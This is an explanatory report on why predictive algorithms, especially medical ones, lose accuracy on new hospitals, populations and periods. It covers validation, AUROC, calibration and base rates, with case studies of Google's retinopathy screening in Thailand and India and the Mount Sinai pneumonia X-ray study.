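# Evidence that algorithms fail to achieve their goals on new cases, settings and data

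## What does it mean for an algorithm to work on new cases?

A predictive algorithm uses the recorded facts of a case to estimate something nobody yet knows about it, such as whether a tumour is malignant or whether a borrower will repay a loan. Hospitals, banks, courts and welfare offices use these estimates to decide whom to treat and whom to investigate. Most of these algorithms now come from machine learning, in which a computer fits a rule, called a model, to past cases instead of a person writing the rule by hand. Models often do well in their developers' tests. Some then do worse with other people, in another place or a few years later, while others do almost as well as before. Judging which has happened takes care, because a model can work in one sense and fail in another.

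### Building a model and testing it

Developers build a model from examples, called training data. For a model of ovarian cancer, each example records a woman's age, the size of her ovarian tumour on ultrasound, and what the pathologist found after surgery. A fitting procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the pathologists' findings as closely as possible. The finished model then uses a new woman's age and tumour size to estimate the probability that she has cancer.

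Agreement with the training data is weak evidence that an algorithm will work on new cases, because a flexible model can match almost any data. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, using the records of 20,207 trauma patients, of whom 3,089 died within 28 days. They drew samples of various sizes, down to 200 people, and fitted a model to predict death from four clinical facts, such as age and blood pressure, and ten columns of random noise. The model scored 0.815 when fitted to the full set, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When it was fitted to small samples and scored on those same samples, its scores ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and were on average much too high. The model had matched accidents of the sample that other groups of patients would not share, which statisticians call overfitting.

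Developers hold back some of the data, fit the model to the rest, and score it on the cases they held back. Cross-validation makes fuller use of the data. Developers split it into five or ten parts, fit the model on all but one, score it on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been left out once. Testing on unseen cases from the same source as the training data is called internal validation. For example, a hospital might build a model on a random 70% of its patients and test it on the other 30%. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the hope that the held-out set "will serve as a fresh sample".

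What would make the hope reasonable? The score on held-out cases is an average error over a limited number of them. What a user wants to know is the expected error, the average over an endless supply of further cases. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions under which the first number is a good estimate of the second:

1. The held-out cases played no part in building the model.
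2. They are independent draws from a single distribution, meaning a fixed pattern of which cases turn up, how often, and with what outcomes.
3. There are enough of them.

Developers can largely control the size of the test set and its separation from the training data, though they sometimes make mistakes. For example, if they try many models on one held-out set and keep the best, its score overstates its performance. However, whether all cases come from a single distribution depends on the world outside their control. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that nobody can test this condition directly and that it limits the population for which the estimate holds. A held-out test predicts performance on future cases only if they come from the same distribution as the past ones.

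An algorithm can do worse on new cases even when people try hard to keep everything the same. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs on which researchers have long ranked image-recognition programs. In 2019 Recht and colleagues rebuilt it by following the original collection procedure, and by Freiesleben and Zezulka's account the old models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures. The ranking of the models stayed the same, so the old test was still useful for comparing them, but it overstated how well they would do on new pictures.

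Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. It occurs, for example, when a model trained on scans from one make of scanner is applied to scans from another. Researchers can find out how much the shift matters through external validation, which means testing the model on cases from another place, population or period. For example, ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, was developed using data on 5,909 patients from 1999 to 2012. A later study tested it on 894 women from 2015 to 2019.

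Collins and colleagues think it is misleading to call a model "validated" after such a study, because the word sounds like a seal of approval and many models that have undergone some validation still perform poorly. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues that no model should be called validated, and that one external test shows only how a model performed in one place at one time. This seems right, but such tests are still useful, and a model that has done well in dozens of them deserves more trust than a model with only one.

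### How new is a new case?

The new cases most similar to the old ones are patients who arrive a week later at the same hospital, with the same doctors and machines. Internal validation addresses only such cases.

An algorithm may also be used at the same place years later, when patients are older, treatments have improved and record-keeping has changed. Distribution shift that develops over time at one place is called drift, and testing the algorithm on later cases from that place can reveal it.

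Moving an algorithm to a new setting, such as from one hospital to another or from a hospital to a nursing home, is a bigger step. So is using it on a new population, such as children when the training data included only adults. In *Perspectives on validation of clinical predictive algorithms*, de Hond, Shah and colleagues (2023) sort external tests into later periods, new places and new "domains", which can differ in their patients or type of institution. They want developers to state which of these they have tested, because success in one does not guarantee success in the others. For example, a model that performed well for five years in Leiden may never have been tested on patients from anywhere else.

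In practice, the kinds of novelty occur together. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries. At the specialist cancer centres, 26% of patients had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres. Moving a model from a specialist centre to one of the others therefore changes both the setting and the population.

An algorithm does not always perform worse in a new setting. The developers of a British model for predicting which COVID-19 inpatients would deteriorate had data on 74,944 people in nine regions. They left out each region in turn, built the model on the other eight and tested it on the missing one. Collins and colleagues report scores between 0.75 and 0.77 in every region, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. These tests covered new places, but only within one country and one epidemic.

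### Measuring performance

That scale is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen woman with a malignant tumour than to a randomly chosen woman with a benign one. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) use the 894 women in the later ADNEX study as an example. The AUROC was 0.91, which means the model put about 91 of every 100 such pairs in the right order.

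The AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability from ADNEX by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, although even a woman at extreme risk would then look safe. Calibration, which the AUROC does not measure, is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a weather service forecasts a 20% chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about twenty of them. ADNEX somewhat underestimated the women's risk overall. They had 23% more cancers than its probabilities added up to.

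To act on a probability, somebody has to pick a threshold, the score above which the system raises an alert or makes a decision. With ADNEX, doctors often use 10% and opt for the more extensive operation above it. The choice involves a value judgement, because a 10% threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one that a patient with cancer needed.

Once there is a threshold, one can count. Of the 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour, so the base rate, which is how common the condition is among the cases seen, was 49%. At the 10% threshold the counts were these:

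| | Malignant | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 414 | 164 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 296 |

Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the model flags (414 of 434, or 95%). Specificity is the share of negative cases that it leaves unflagged (296 of 460, or 64%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive (414 of 578, or 72%). Sensitivity and specificity measure how the model performs on cases grouped by their true status. A doctor who sees an alert doesn't know that status yet, and so needs the positive predictive value.

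### One test at three base rates

Positive predictive value depends on the base rate in the place where people use the model.

Take a test with 97% sensitivity and 96% specificity, and give it to 10,000 people of whom 20% have the condition. That makes 2,000 people with it, and the test flags 97% of them, or 1,940. Of the 8,000 without it, the test wrongly flags 4%, or 320. Altogether it flags 2,260 people, and 1,940 of those are true positives, which is 86%. In general:

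positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Now take the identical test to places where the condition is rarer.

| Base rate | People with the condition | True alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,940 | 320 | 1,940 ÷ 2,260 = 86% |
| 4% | 400 | 388 | 384 | 388 ÷ 772 = 50% |
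| 1% | 100 | 97 | 396 | 97 ÷ 493 = 20% |

The same test produces alerts that are nearly always right at the first place, right about half the time at the second, and wrong four times in five at the third. Its alerts become less reliable because true alerts become much rarer, while the number of false alerts barely grows. Staff who learned to trust the alert at the first place would be badly misled at the third.

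Base rates also affect the positive predictive value of real systems. *AETHER* studied a smartphone system that monitors transplanted tissue for a failing blood supply. In the study, 24% of patients had the problem and the positive predictive value was 0.71. At a more typical base rate of 5%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the projected value is about 0.29.

When a condition is rare, specificity can affect positive predictive value more than sensitivity does, because nearly everyone tested is healthy and even a small drop in specificity adds many false positives. *A Fast and Generalizable Deep Neural Network for the Detection of Atrial Fibrillation* describes a model that looks for an irregular heartbeat. On one collection of recordings it caught only 58.3% of cases, with a specificity of 99.3%. On another it caught 99.2%, with a specificity of 89.7%. At a base rate of 2%, roughly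 that of community screening, the positive predictive value would be 63% with the first pair of figures and about 16% with the second, even though the model caught far more cases on the second collection.

These calculations hold sensitivity and specificity fixed, which is a simplification. Where a disease is rarer, the cases are often milder too, and then both figures can change.

### Three questions about one system

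"Does it still work?" therefore breaks up into separate questions, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Does the system still tell cases apart?
2. Does its threshold still suit?
3. Does using it still bring the result that people wanted?

The AUROC measures how well a model tells cases apart, and it can stay steady for years while a decision threshold becomes unsuitable. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) describe how this happened with EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. The AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no downward trend. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6% and deaths had fallen to 2.8%. A surgeon who turned people away above some fixed predicted risk would then have been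 refusing patients whose actual risk was much lower than predicted.

Poor calibration does not always make a model unreliable at the threshold for a decision. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, used data from 38,642 patients to test a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. It overestimated the risk for patients at highest risk, in places by as much as 30 percentage points, but doctors would treat high-risk and very high-risk patients in much the same way. The predictions were accurate between 5% and 10%, where a treatment decision might depend on them.

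No accuracy figure can establish whether using the system brings the wanted result. Van Calster and colleagues (2024) call it inappropriate to conclude from good discrimination and calibration that a model can aid decisions about surgery. Freiesleben and Zezulka likewise treat the step from a score to a decision as a separate inference, which requires that the decision rule reflect what people value, be fair across groups, and not harm the wider system.

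An invented example shows how much a model's accuracy can differ from the results of using it. A city trains a model to predict which tenants will be evicted, so that caseworkers can step in early. Of every 1,000 tenants, 100 would be evicted without help. The model flags 200 tenants, including 80 of those 100. Caseworkers phone all 200 within a week and offer a grant towards their unpaid rent, which prevents 40 of the 80 evictions.

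A second city adopts the model. Its tenants are so similar to the first city's that the AUROC is the same, and the model again flags 200 in every 1,000, including 80 of the 100 who would lose their homes without help. The city has enough staff to phone everyone on the list, so the threshold suits it too, but it has no money for grants. The caseworkers can offer only sympathy and a leaflet, and 100 tenants in every 1,000 still lose their homes.

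The numbers can also make a model look worse than it is. Of the 200 tenants flagged in the first city, 80 would have been evicted without help, but the grants prevented 40 of those evictions. An analyst who looked only at the records would see 40 evictions among the 200 tenants and conclude that the positive predictive value had dropped from 40% to 20%. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) warn that once people act on a prediction, nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. To learn what the phone calls and grants achieved, the city would have to compare the tenants it called with similar tenants it didn't call.

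## What did Neff, McGrath and Prakash find, and do their cases hold up?

In August 2020, Neff, McGrath and Prakash of the Oxford Internet Institute published *AI @ Work*, a report on what happens when employers bring artificial intelligence into existing workplaces. They analysed more than 400 news, academic and industry reports, mostly from 2019 and 2020, and concluded that the conditions in which people build these systems often differ greatly from those in which people use them. Two of their examples are medical algorithms, one for eye disease and one for pneumonia. Researchers have published detailed measurements of both, which we can use to check the report's claims.

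### How the authors searched

Neff, McGrath and Prakash used qualitative media analysis, which means reading many published accounts and looking for patterns in them. They searched two large databases of news and journal articles, entered a short plot summary of each story in a grid, and drew their themes from the summaries. They deliberately looked for failures, including AI "failing to scale" and products sold as AI when people were actually doing the work.

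They sorted what they found into problems of integration, reliance and transparency. Integration problems arise when a workplace is not ready for a system, for example because its data are messier than the data the developers had. Reliance problems arise when people trust a system too much or too little, or give it decisions that are too complex for it. Amazon, for example, used ten years of résumés from a mostly male workforce to build a program that rated job applicants, and abandoned it after finding that it discriminated against women. Transparency problems arise when users can't see what work a system requires or who does it. For example, Amazon did not mention in its terms for a home security camera that workers in India and Romania reviewed some of the footage.

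Much of the report is therefore about labour and privacy, and only part of it covers how algorithms perform on new cases. In discussing integration, Neff, McGrath and Prakash write that moving a system from one organisation to another is often hard because organisations collect, manage and use data differently. Their one supporting case is the program that looked for pneumonia on chest X-rays.

Neff and colleagues tested no algorithms. They deliberately looked for stories that ran against the usual company publicity and used only published accounts in English, all of which they acknowledge as limits. Their report shows what kinds of failure occur but not how common they are, because a search like this would find plenty of failures whether one system in ten failed or nine in ten. Their summary still describes workplace AI as "frequently ineffective", and nothing in the method supports the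 word "frequently".

Most of the recommendations make sense no matter how common the failures are. Companies should tell clients clearly what a system does and how long it takes to set up. They should also train workers to expect mistakes and use their own judgement, and disclose who does the human part of the work and where, perhaps with a label like "Made in China" on clothing. Oddly, none of the recommendations is to test a system on local cases before relying on it, though both medical cases are good arguments for doing so.

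Neff, McGrath and Prakash took both of those cases from journalism. They cite a magazine article for the eye disease system and a news story for the X-rays, so some details reached them secondhand.

### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This is called diabetic retinopathy, and it can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (Heaven, 2020), which Neff and colleagues cite, explains that Thailand was interested in automation because it had about 4.5 million patients and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' retinas and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and the process could take up to ten weeks. Google's neural network could in principle grade a picture in under ten minutes.

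Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied what happened when nurses in eleven Thai clinics began to use the system. Over eight months, they visited the clinics, watched the screening and interviewed the nurses.

The main problem was the photographs. Google had trained the network on high-quality images and designed the system to reject any below a certain standard. In the clinics, nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and Heaven reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher who discussed the study in *From Proof of Concept to Production*, notes that some clinics kept the ceiling lights on during the photographs. He also describes a case nobody had planned for, in which a nurse couldn't get a single clean picture of a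 retina, so she took two partial ones and wanted a diagnosis from the pair.

When the system rejected a picture, the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This annoyed nurses most when they could see no sign of disease in the picture and thought the trip pointless. Slow internet connections also caused delays, because the system graded the images on remote computers. One nurse told the researchers that her clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours, although people had been waiting since 6 a.m.

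The nurses also saw advantages. When the system worked, it gave results at once, and one nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own found it a great help. Beede and colleagues report that, before the system arrived, several nurses had complained that doctors dismissed their readings of the photographs. These nurses hoped the network's results would support their readings.

Neff and colleagues describe the rejected images, the bad light and the frustration correctly, although they leave out the slow internet. But their account is misleading about accuracy. They write that the system was accurate 90% of the time in the lab, then describe how busy and stressful real clinics are, so a reader would naturally conclude that it became less accurate in Thailand. Beede and colleagues did not find a drop in accuracy, and their fieldwork was not designed to measure one.

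The fieldwork ran alongside another team's study of the system's accuracy in Thai clinics, as Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. That study's results came out two years later, so Neff and colleagues could not have known them. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, used the system on 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system made its recommendation while the patient was still there. As a safeguard, regional retina specialists checked every image, and a separate panel of specialists decided the correct answer.

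For retinopathy serious enough to threaten sight, the results were these:

| | Google's system | Regional retina specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of patients classified correctly) | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 79.2% | 75.6% |

The system caught more of the serious cases than the specialists did, with about the same rate of false alarms. The differences in accuracy and specificity are small enough to be due to chance, but the difference in sensitivity probably isn't.

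The two studies therefore describe the same project and do not contradict each other. They share authors and took place in the same national screening programme, though they may not have covered exactly the same places, since one involved eleven clinics and the other nine sites. Raumviboonsuk and colleagues measured how often the system was right about patients' eyes, while Beede and colleagues observed what nurses and patients had to do to get a result from it. The system was accurate in real life and still caused a lot of trouble, so a headline saying it was accurate in the lab but failed in real life doesn't fit either study very well.

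### Were the rejections mistakes?

If the pictures were good enough for a specialist to read, the system was too strict. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* provides some evidence on this from a test on about 30,000 stored Thai photographs, done before the clinics used the system. The researchers asked expert adjudicators to review a sample of the photographs on which the system and the regional graders disagreed about whether the image was good enough to grade. The adjudicators agreed with the system 71% of the time.

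The Thai screening programme also produced bad photographs before the system arrived. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras on the Performance* covers 19,408 images from that period, and 20.9% of them were ungradable, close to the share that the system rejected in the clinics. The system changed what happened after a bad photograph, because the original study rules required an automatic referral for each rejection.

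The researchers fixed part of this without modifying the network. Beede explains that after seeing the effect on patients, they changed the rules so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images alongside the patient's medical records before anyone had to travel. This spared some patients an unnecessary trip and a day off work, but it took up some of the specialists' time that the system was meant to save.

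The share of rejected images also varied widely around the average, from 8% to 39% in the prospective Thai study, according to a 2026 review in Retinal Physician, a magazine for eye doctors. Every site had the same network, so the spread probably comes from the lighting, cameras, staff and patients. Even with the revised rules, 31.5% of the 7,651 patients were referred for eye disease, poor eyesight or an ungradable image, which is a heavy load for a country with 200 retinal specialists.

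### The same system in India

Google's system has had a much larger trial in the southern Indian state of Tamil Nadu, where it has screened more than 600,000 people. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked its performance on random samples of images drawn roughly every three months from January 2019 to July 2023. Three American ophthalmologists graded each image. The final sample had one photograph from each of 4,537 patients at 45 sites, and the graders could read 3,941 of the photographs.

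For the two most advanced stages of retinopathy, the system's sensitivity was 97.0% and its specificity was 96.4%. It classified four patients with advanced disease as "moderate", but patients in that group also got a referral, so every patient with advanced disease in the sample got one.

Only 3.7% of the patients had advanced disease, so the low positive predictive value (50.7%) is not a sign that the system had got worse. In the earlier example, a test with similar sensitivity and specificity had almost the same positive predictive value at a base rate of 4%.

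This 50.7% isn't comparable with the 79.2% from Thailand, because the Thai figure covers a broader group of patients, including those with swelling at the centre of the retina. For the same broader group in India, the positive predictive value was 67.9%, with 95.9% sensitivity and 94.9% specificity. The remaining gap between the countries could come entirely from a higher base rate among the Thai patients.

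Brant and colleagues also collected the system's earlier results, which help show whether it lost accuracy between the laboratory and the clinic. On stored photographs from two rounds of Thai screening, it caught 95.0% and then 90.1% of sight-threatening cases. In the live Thai clinics it caught 91.4%, which is between those figures.

There are three reasons to discount the Indian results a little. The developers had used images from three Indian hospitals to build the network, so India was not completely new to it and was an easier test than Thailand. The study team included employees of Google and its sister company Verily. The team also kept only images on which all three graders reached a consensus, which may have removed some of the hardest cases. I expect these factors raised the results slightly, but not by enough to turn a poor result into 97%.

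The system still rejected 20.9% of the Indian photographs, while the human graders found 13.1% unreadable. It rejected about a third of those from patients over 60, possibly because cataracts are more common at that age and pupils open less. In total it rejected 947 photographs, more than the 674 in which it found moderate or worse retinopathy. Either result was a reason for referral under the programme's rules.

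Brant and colleagues explain that this was a choice. The system has one threshold for disease and another for image quality, and Google set the quality threshold high so that the network would grade only clear pictures. The sensitivity of 97.0% applies only to gradable photographs, so some of the system's accuracy comes from excluding the difficult ones. A clinic could lower the quality threshold and send fewer people away, but it would get more wrong answers.

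### Unusable photographs in other programmes

Other systems have had the same difficulty, to very different degrees. Researchers at Temple University in Philadelphia compared nine primary care practices with two eye clinics, and The Hospitalist reported their results in 2024. In primary care, 42.5% of the photographs were ungradable, compared with 14.5% in the eye clinics. Some primary care photographs showed an eyelid or the curtains. All the camera operators had received training, but the eye clinics used specialist photographers and the practices used medical assistants.

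Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025), worked hard to get good pictures at a health centre in Punjab. They trained the optometrists for 15 days, darkened a room by sealing its windows, and had patients sit there for at least two minutes so their pupils would widen. The system they used, which was not Google's, then rejected only 4 of 686 eyes.

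| Setting | Refused by the system | Unreadable to human graders |
|---|---|---|
| Thai clinics (Heaven) | over 20% | not given |
| Tamil Nadu (Brant and colleagues) | 20.9% | 13.1% |
| Punjab health centre (Duggal and colleagues) | 0.6% | 7.3% |

The dark room probably helped keep the rejection rate in Punjab low. But human graders found 50 of the 686 eyes unreadable, and the system graded 46 of those. Of the 50 eyes, 21 had cataracts. A low rejection rate can therefore mean that the photographs are good or that the system accepts photographs it should refuse, and only a comparison with human graders can show which is true.

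Duggal and colleagues also found that systems on the market differ widely. When they first tried three of them on 250 patients, specificity ranged from 14% to 96%. The worst of the three reported retinopathy in 89% of eyes, when the true figure was about 27%. So we can't assume that the good results of Google's system are typical of eye-screening software. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* describes another product, developed on hospital photographs of dilated eyes. When field workers in India went from house to house and photographed undilated eyes with handheld cameras, its sensitivity was 72%.

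A pilot in New Zealand had similar trouble with photographs. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in healthcare in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Dobson, Jin and Whittaker, 2026) describes how lay health workers took retinal pictures at seven practices serving Pacific communities. Patients might have to come back if a picture wasn't good enough. The workers needed several weeks of on-site help before they felt confident. One of the two AI systems was built from New Zealand data, but the team still had doubts about how it handled differences in retinal pigmentation.

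### Did the screening save anyone's sight?

Google's system could distinguish diseased eyes from healthy ones in both Thailand and India, at least in the photographs it accepted. Its disease threshold seems to have worked reasonably well in both programmes, though it produced many false alarms in the Indian clinics. Its quality threshold worked badly in the Thai clinics until the researchers changed what happened to rejected images.

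Screening is meant to prevent blindness, but none of these studies measured whether it did. In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary on the Thai accuracy study, Yuan and Lee (2022) call the advantages for care "implied but unproven". They point out that a system might find more disease in a country that lacks the specialists to treat it.

Some evidence from other systems is encouraging. Retinal Physician cites a randomised trial of young people with diabetes in which every participant offered AI screening on the spot completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those given an ordinary referral. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a review of several studies, found that patients were also more likely to attend their next appointment after AI screening. However, those studies lacked data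 on ungradable images, so they may have missed the patients for whom the process worked worst.

In Punjab the process broke down after the screening. The health centre referred 64 people. Duggal and colleagues reached 28 of them a month later, and only nine had followed the advice. Five people had gone to places that offered no eye care. The most common reason for not going at all was the harvest.

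### The pneumonia X-rays

In their other medical case, Neff and colleagues report that doctors at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York used machine learning on chest X-rays to predict which patients had a higher risk of pneumonia. They say the system worked well there but poorly at other hospitals, because it had learned to recognise X-rays from portable machines, which Mount Sinai used for its sickest patients.

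The original study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), differs from this account. The researchers trained neural networks on stored X-rays and simulated a screening task; no doctor used the system to care for patients. Neff and colleagues also attribute the problem to "unsupervised" machine learning, in which a program looks for patterns in data without labels. But each X-ray in the study had a label for pneumonia, taken from the radiologist's written report.

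The explanation about portable machines began as a guess and came to be treated as a finding. Zech and colleagues wrote that a network "could potentially learn" to associate portable scanners with pneumonia, but they did not show that theirs had done so. They did show that a network could tell portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%).

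The study's main experiment used 158,323 X-rays from three American sources: Mount Sinai, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The researchers trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They then tested each on X-rays from patients it had not seen. These were the AUROCs:

| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
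|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Five comparisons set a network's score on new cases from its own source against its score on cases from elsewhere. In three, the network did clearly worse when it moved from NIH to Mount Sinai, from Mount Sinai to NIH, and from the two combined to Indiana. In the other two, both involving Indiana, the drop was small enough to be due to chance, but Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real decline.

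The strangest number in the table is 0.931, which the network trained on both sources scored on the two sets of X-rays together. On each set separately, it scored 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH), about the same as the networks trained on one source.

The base rates explain this. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. When the two sets are combined, nearly three-quarters of the pairs that the AUROC compares consist of a Mount Sinai X-ray with pneumonia and an NIH X-ray without it. A model that used no medical information and simply ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would get all those pairs right. Zech and colleagues calculated that such a model would have an AUROC of 0.861.

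When the researchers trained a network only to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, it was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the picture to show left and right. But most regions of a typical image were enough on their own to identify the hospital, so covering the markers would not have solved the problem.

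This still doesn't prove that the pneumonia networks used the hospital as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. To test that, Zech and colleagues put together five training groups, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. Overall, 5% of the patients in each group had pneumonia. The researchers varied only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals.

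| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC on new cases from both | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new cases from its own sources. As the rates became more unequal, it scored better on new cases from its own sources but no better in Indiana. Its Indiana scores appear to fall, but there were too few cases there to be sure. A developer who saw only the scores in the third column would have picked the network that did worst in Indiana. This comparison is the strongest evidence in the study because it rules out most other explanations.

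The experiment doesn't explain every drop in the first table. A network trained only on Mount Sinai images can't have gained anything from differences between hospitals, yet it did worse on the NIH's images. Part of that drop may come from differences between the labels used to train the network and those used to test it. At Mount Sinai, the program that labeled X-rays from radiologists' reports counted an X-ray as positive even when the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. The other sources used stricter labels.

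Neff and colleagues got several details wrong, but the study supports their broader point that a model can learn the peculiarities of one organisation and do worse elsewhere. The study is mainly evidence about how well a model tells cases apart at another hospital. Models did this less well in three comparisons, and the result was unclear in two.

The study gives only indirect evidence about thresholds, because the researchers chose a new one for each test set so that the network would catch about 95% of cases. Even with these adjusted thresholds, the network trained at Mount Sinai wrongly flagged 57% of the X-rays without pneumonia at its own hospital and 91% of them in Indiana. Its predicted risks were also far from the actual rates at the NIH, so a threshold carried over unchanged would probably have done badly there. The study could not show whether such a network would help patients,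 since no doctor acted on its output.

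## How much accuracy do medical algorithms lose with new hospitals and patients?

Reviews of several studies can estimate how often algorithms lose accuracy in a new place and how much they usually lose, which the eye-screening and pneumonia examples can't show. Researchers collect studies that scored an algorithm both on cases from its own source and on cases from elsewhere, then compare the two scores. Most algorithms did worse elsewhere. The typical loss was a few hundredths on the AUROC scale, but a sizeable minority lost far more, and some lost almost nothing.

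### Algorithms that read medical images

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies published between 2015 and early 2021. The studies covered 86 algorithms that used deep learning, which is machine learning with large neural networks, to diagnose patients from images such as X-rays and CT scans. Seventy of the 86 algorithms (81%) did worse on images from other sources than on images from their own source.

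The 81% includes even the smallest losses. AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, an article on a radiology news site, gives the results by size, which work out as follows:

| Change in score on outside images | Algorithms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rose by 0.10 or more | 1 | 1% |
| Rose by 0.05 to 0.10 | 3 | 3% |
| Changed by less than 0.05 | 40 | 47% |
| Fell by 0.05 to 0.10 | 21 | 24% |
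| Fell by 0.10 or more | 21 | 24% |

Of the 70 algorithms that did worse, 28 lost less than 0.05. Many of these small losses could be due to chance, because the outside datasets were mostly smaller than the ones the developers had used. But chance would produce about as many big gains as big losses, and 42 algorithms fell by 0.05 or more while only four rose by that much. So algorithms do tend to do worse, though less dramatically than "81% did worse" suggests.

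A loss of 0.10 in AUROC matters a great deal for a good algorithm, because a fall from 0.90 to 0.80 doubles the number of pairs of patients it ranks in the wrong order.

Yu and colleagues looked for features of the studies that would explain the losses and found none. Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* reports that neither the size of the development dataset nor the number of institutions it came from made a statistically significant difference, although the researchers had expected algorithms built on more data to lose less. The 86 algorithms dealt with very different diseases and body parts, though, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect.

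They also distrust the few large gains. The algorithm that improved most did so on a public collection of breast ultrasound images with very straightforward examples. If an outside test is too easy, a good score on it isn't evidence that the algorithm will work on ordinary patients.

There is less recent evidence on imaging. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, searched for studies published from 2022 to mid-2025 and found only six that met their criteria, all using CT or MRI scans. The median fall in AUROC was about 0.03. On outside scans, specificity rose slightly in two of the four studies that reported it, fell by one percentage point in another, and fell by 24 points in the last. These figures don't support the paper's warning that specificity tends to fall more than sensitivity.

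That last study tested a program that looks for neck fractures. Among older trauma patients it caught 86% of fractures, but its specificity was 70%, compared with 94% on the original data. The study included only 50 people without a fracture, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The review contains careless errors, such as listing prostate cancer as the diagnosis for scans of the nose and throat, and deserves much less weight than the one by Yu and colleagues.

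One of its six studies suggests that developers can reduce the loss. A program that looks for signs of multiple sclerosis on brain scans had an AUROC of 0.836 on outside scans. When the researchers added computer-generated lesions to the program's training data, its AUROC rose to 0.933.

### Risk scores in intensive care

Other algorithms use the numbers in a patient's record instead of images. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies of machine learning models that predict whether an intensive care patient will soon die or develop a serious complication. Only 84 of the studies (15%) included a test at a hospital in a different place. AUROC fell by an average of 0.037 in the 82 studies that reported it, with changes ranging from a fall of 0.391 to a rise of 0.140.

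About half of the models (49.5%) lost more than 0.05, almost exactly the share that Yu and colleagues found among imaging algorithms. The average loss was only 0.037, partly because Rockenschaub and colleagues calculated it with a method that gives little weight to extreme results, including the few very large losses.

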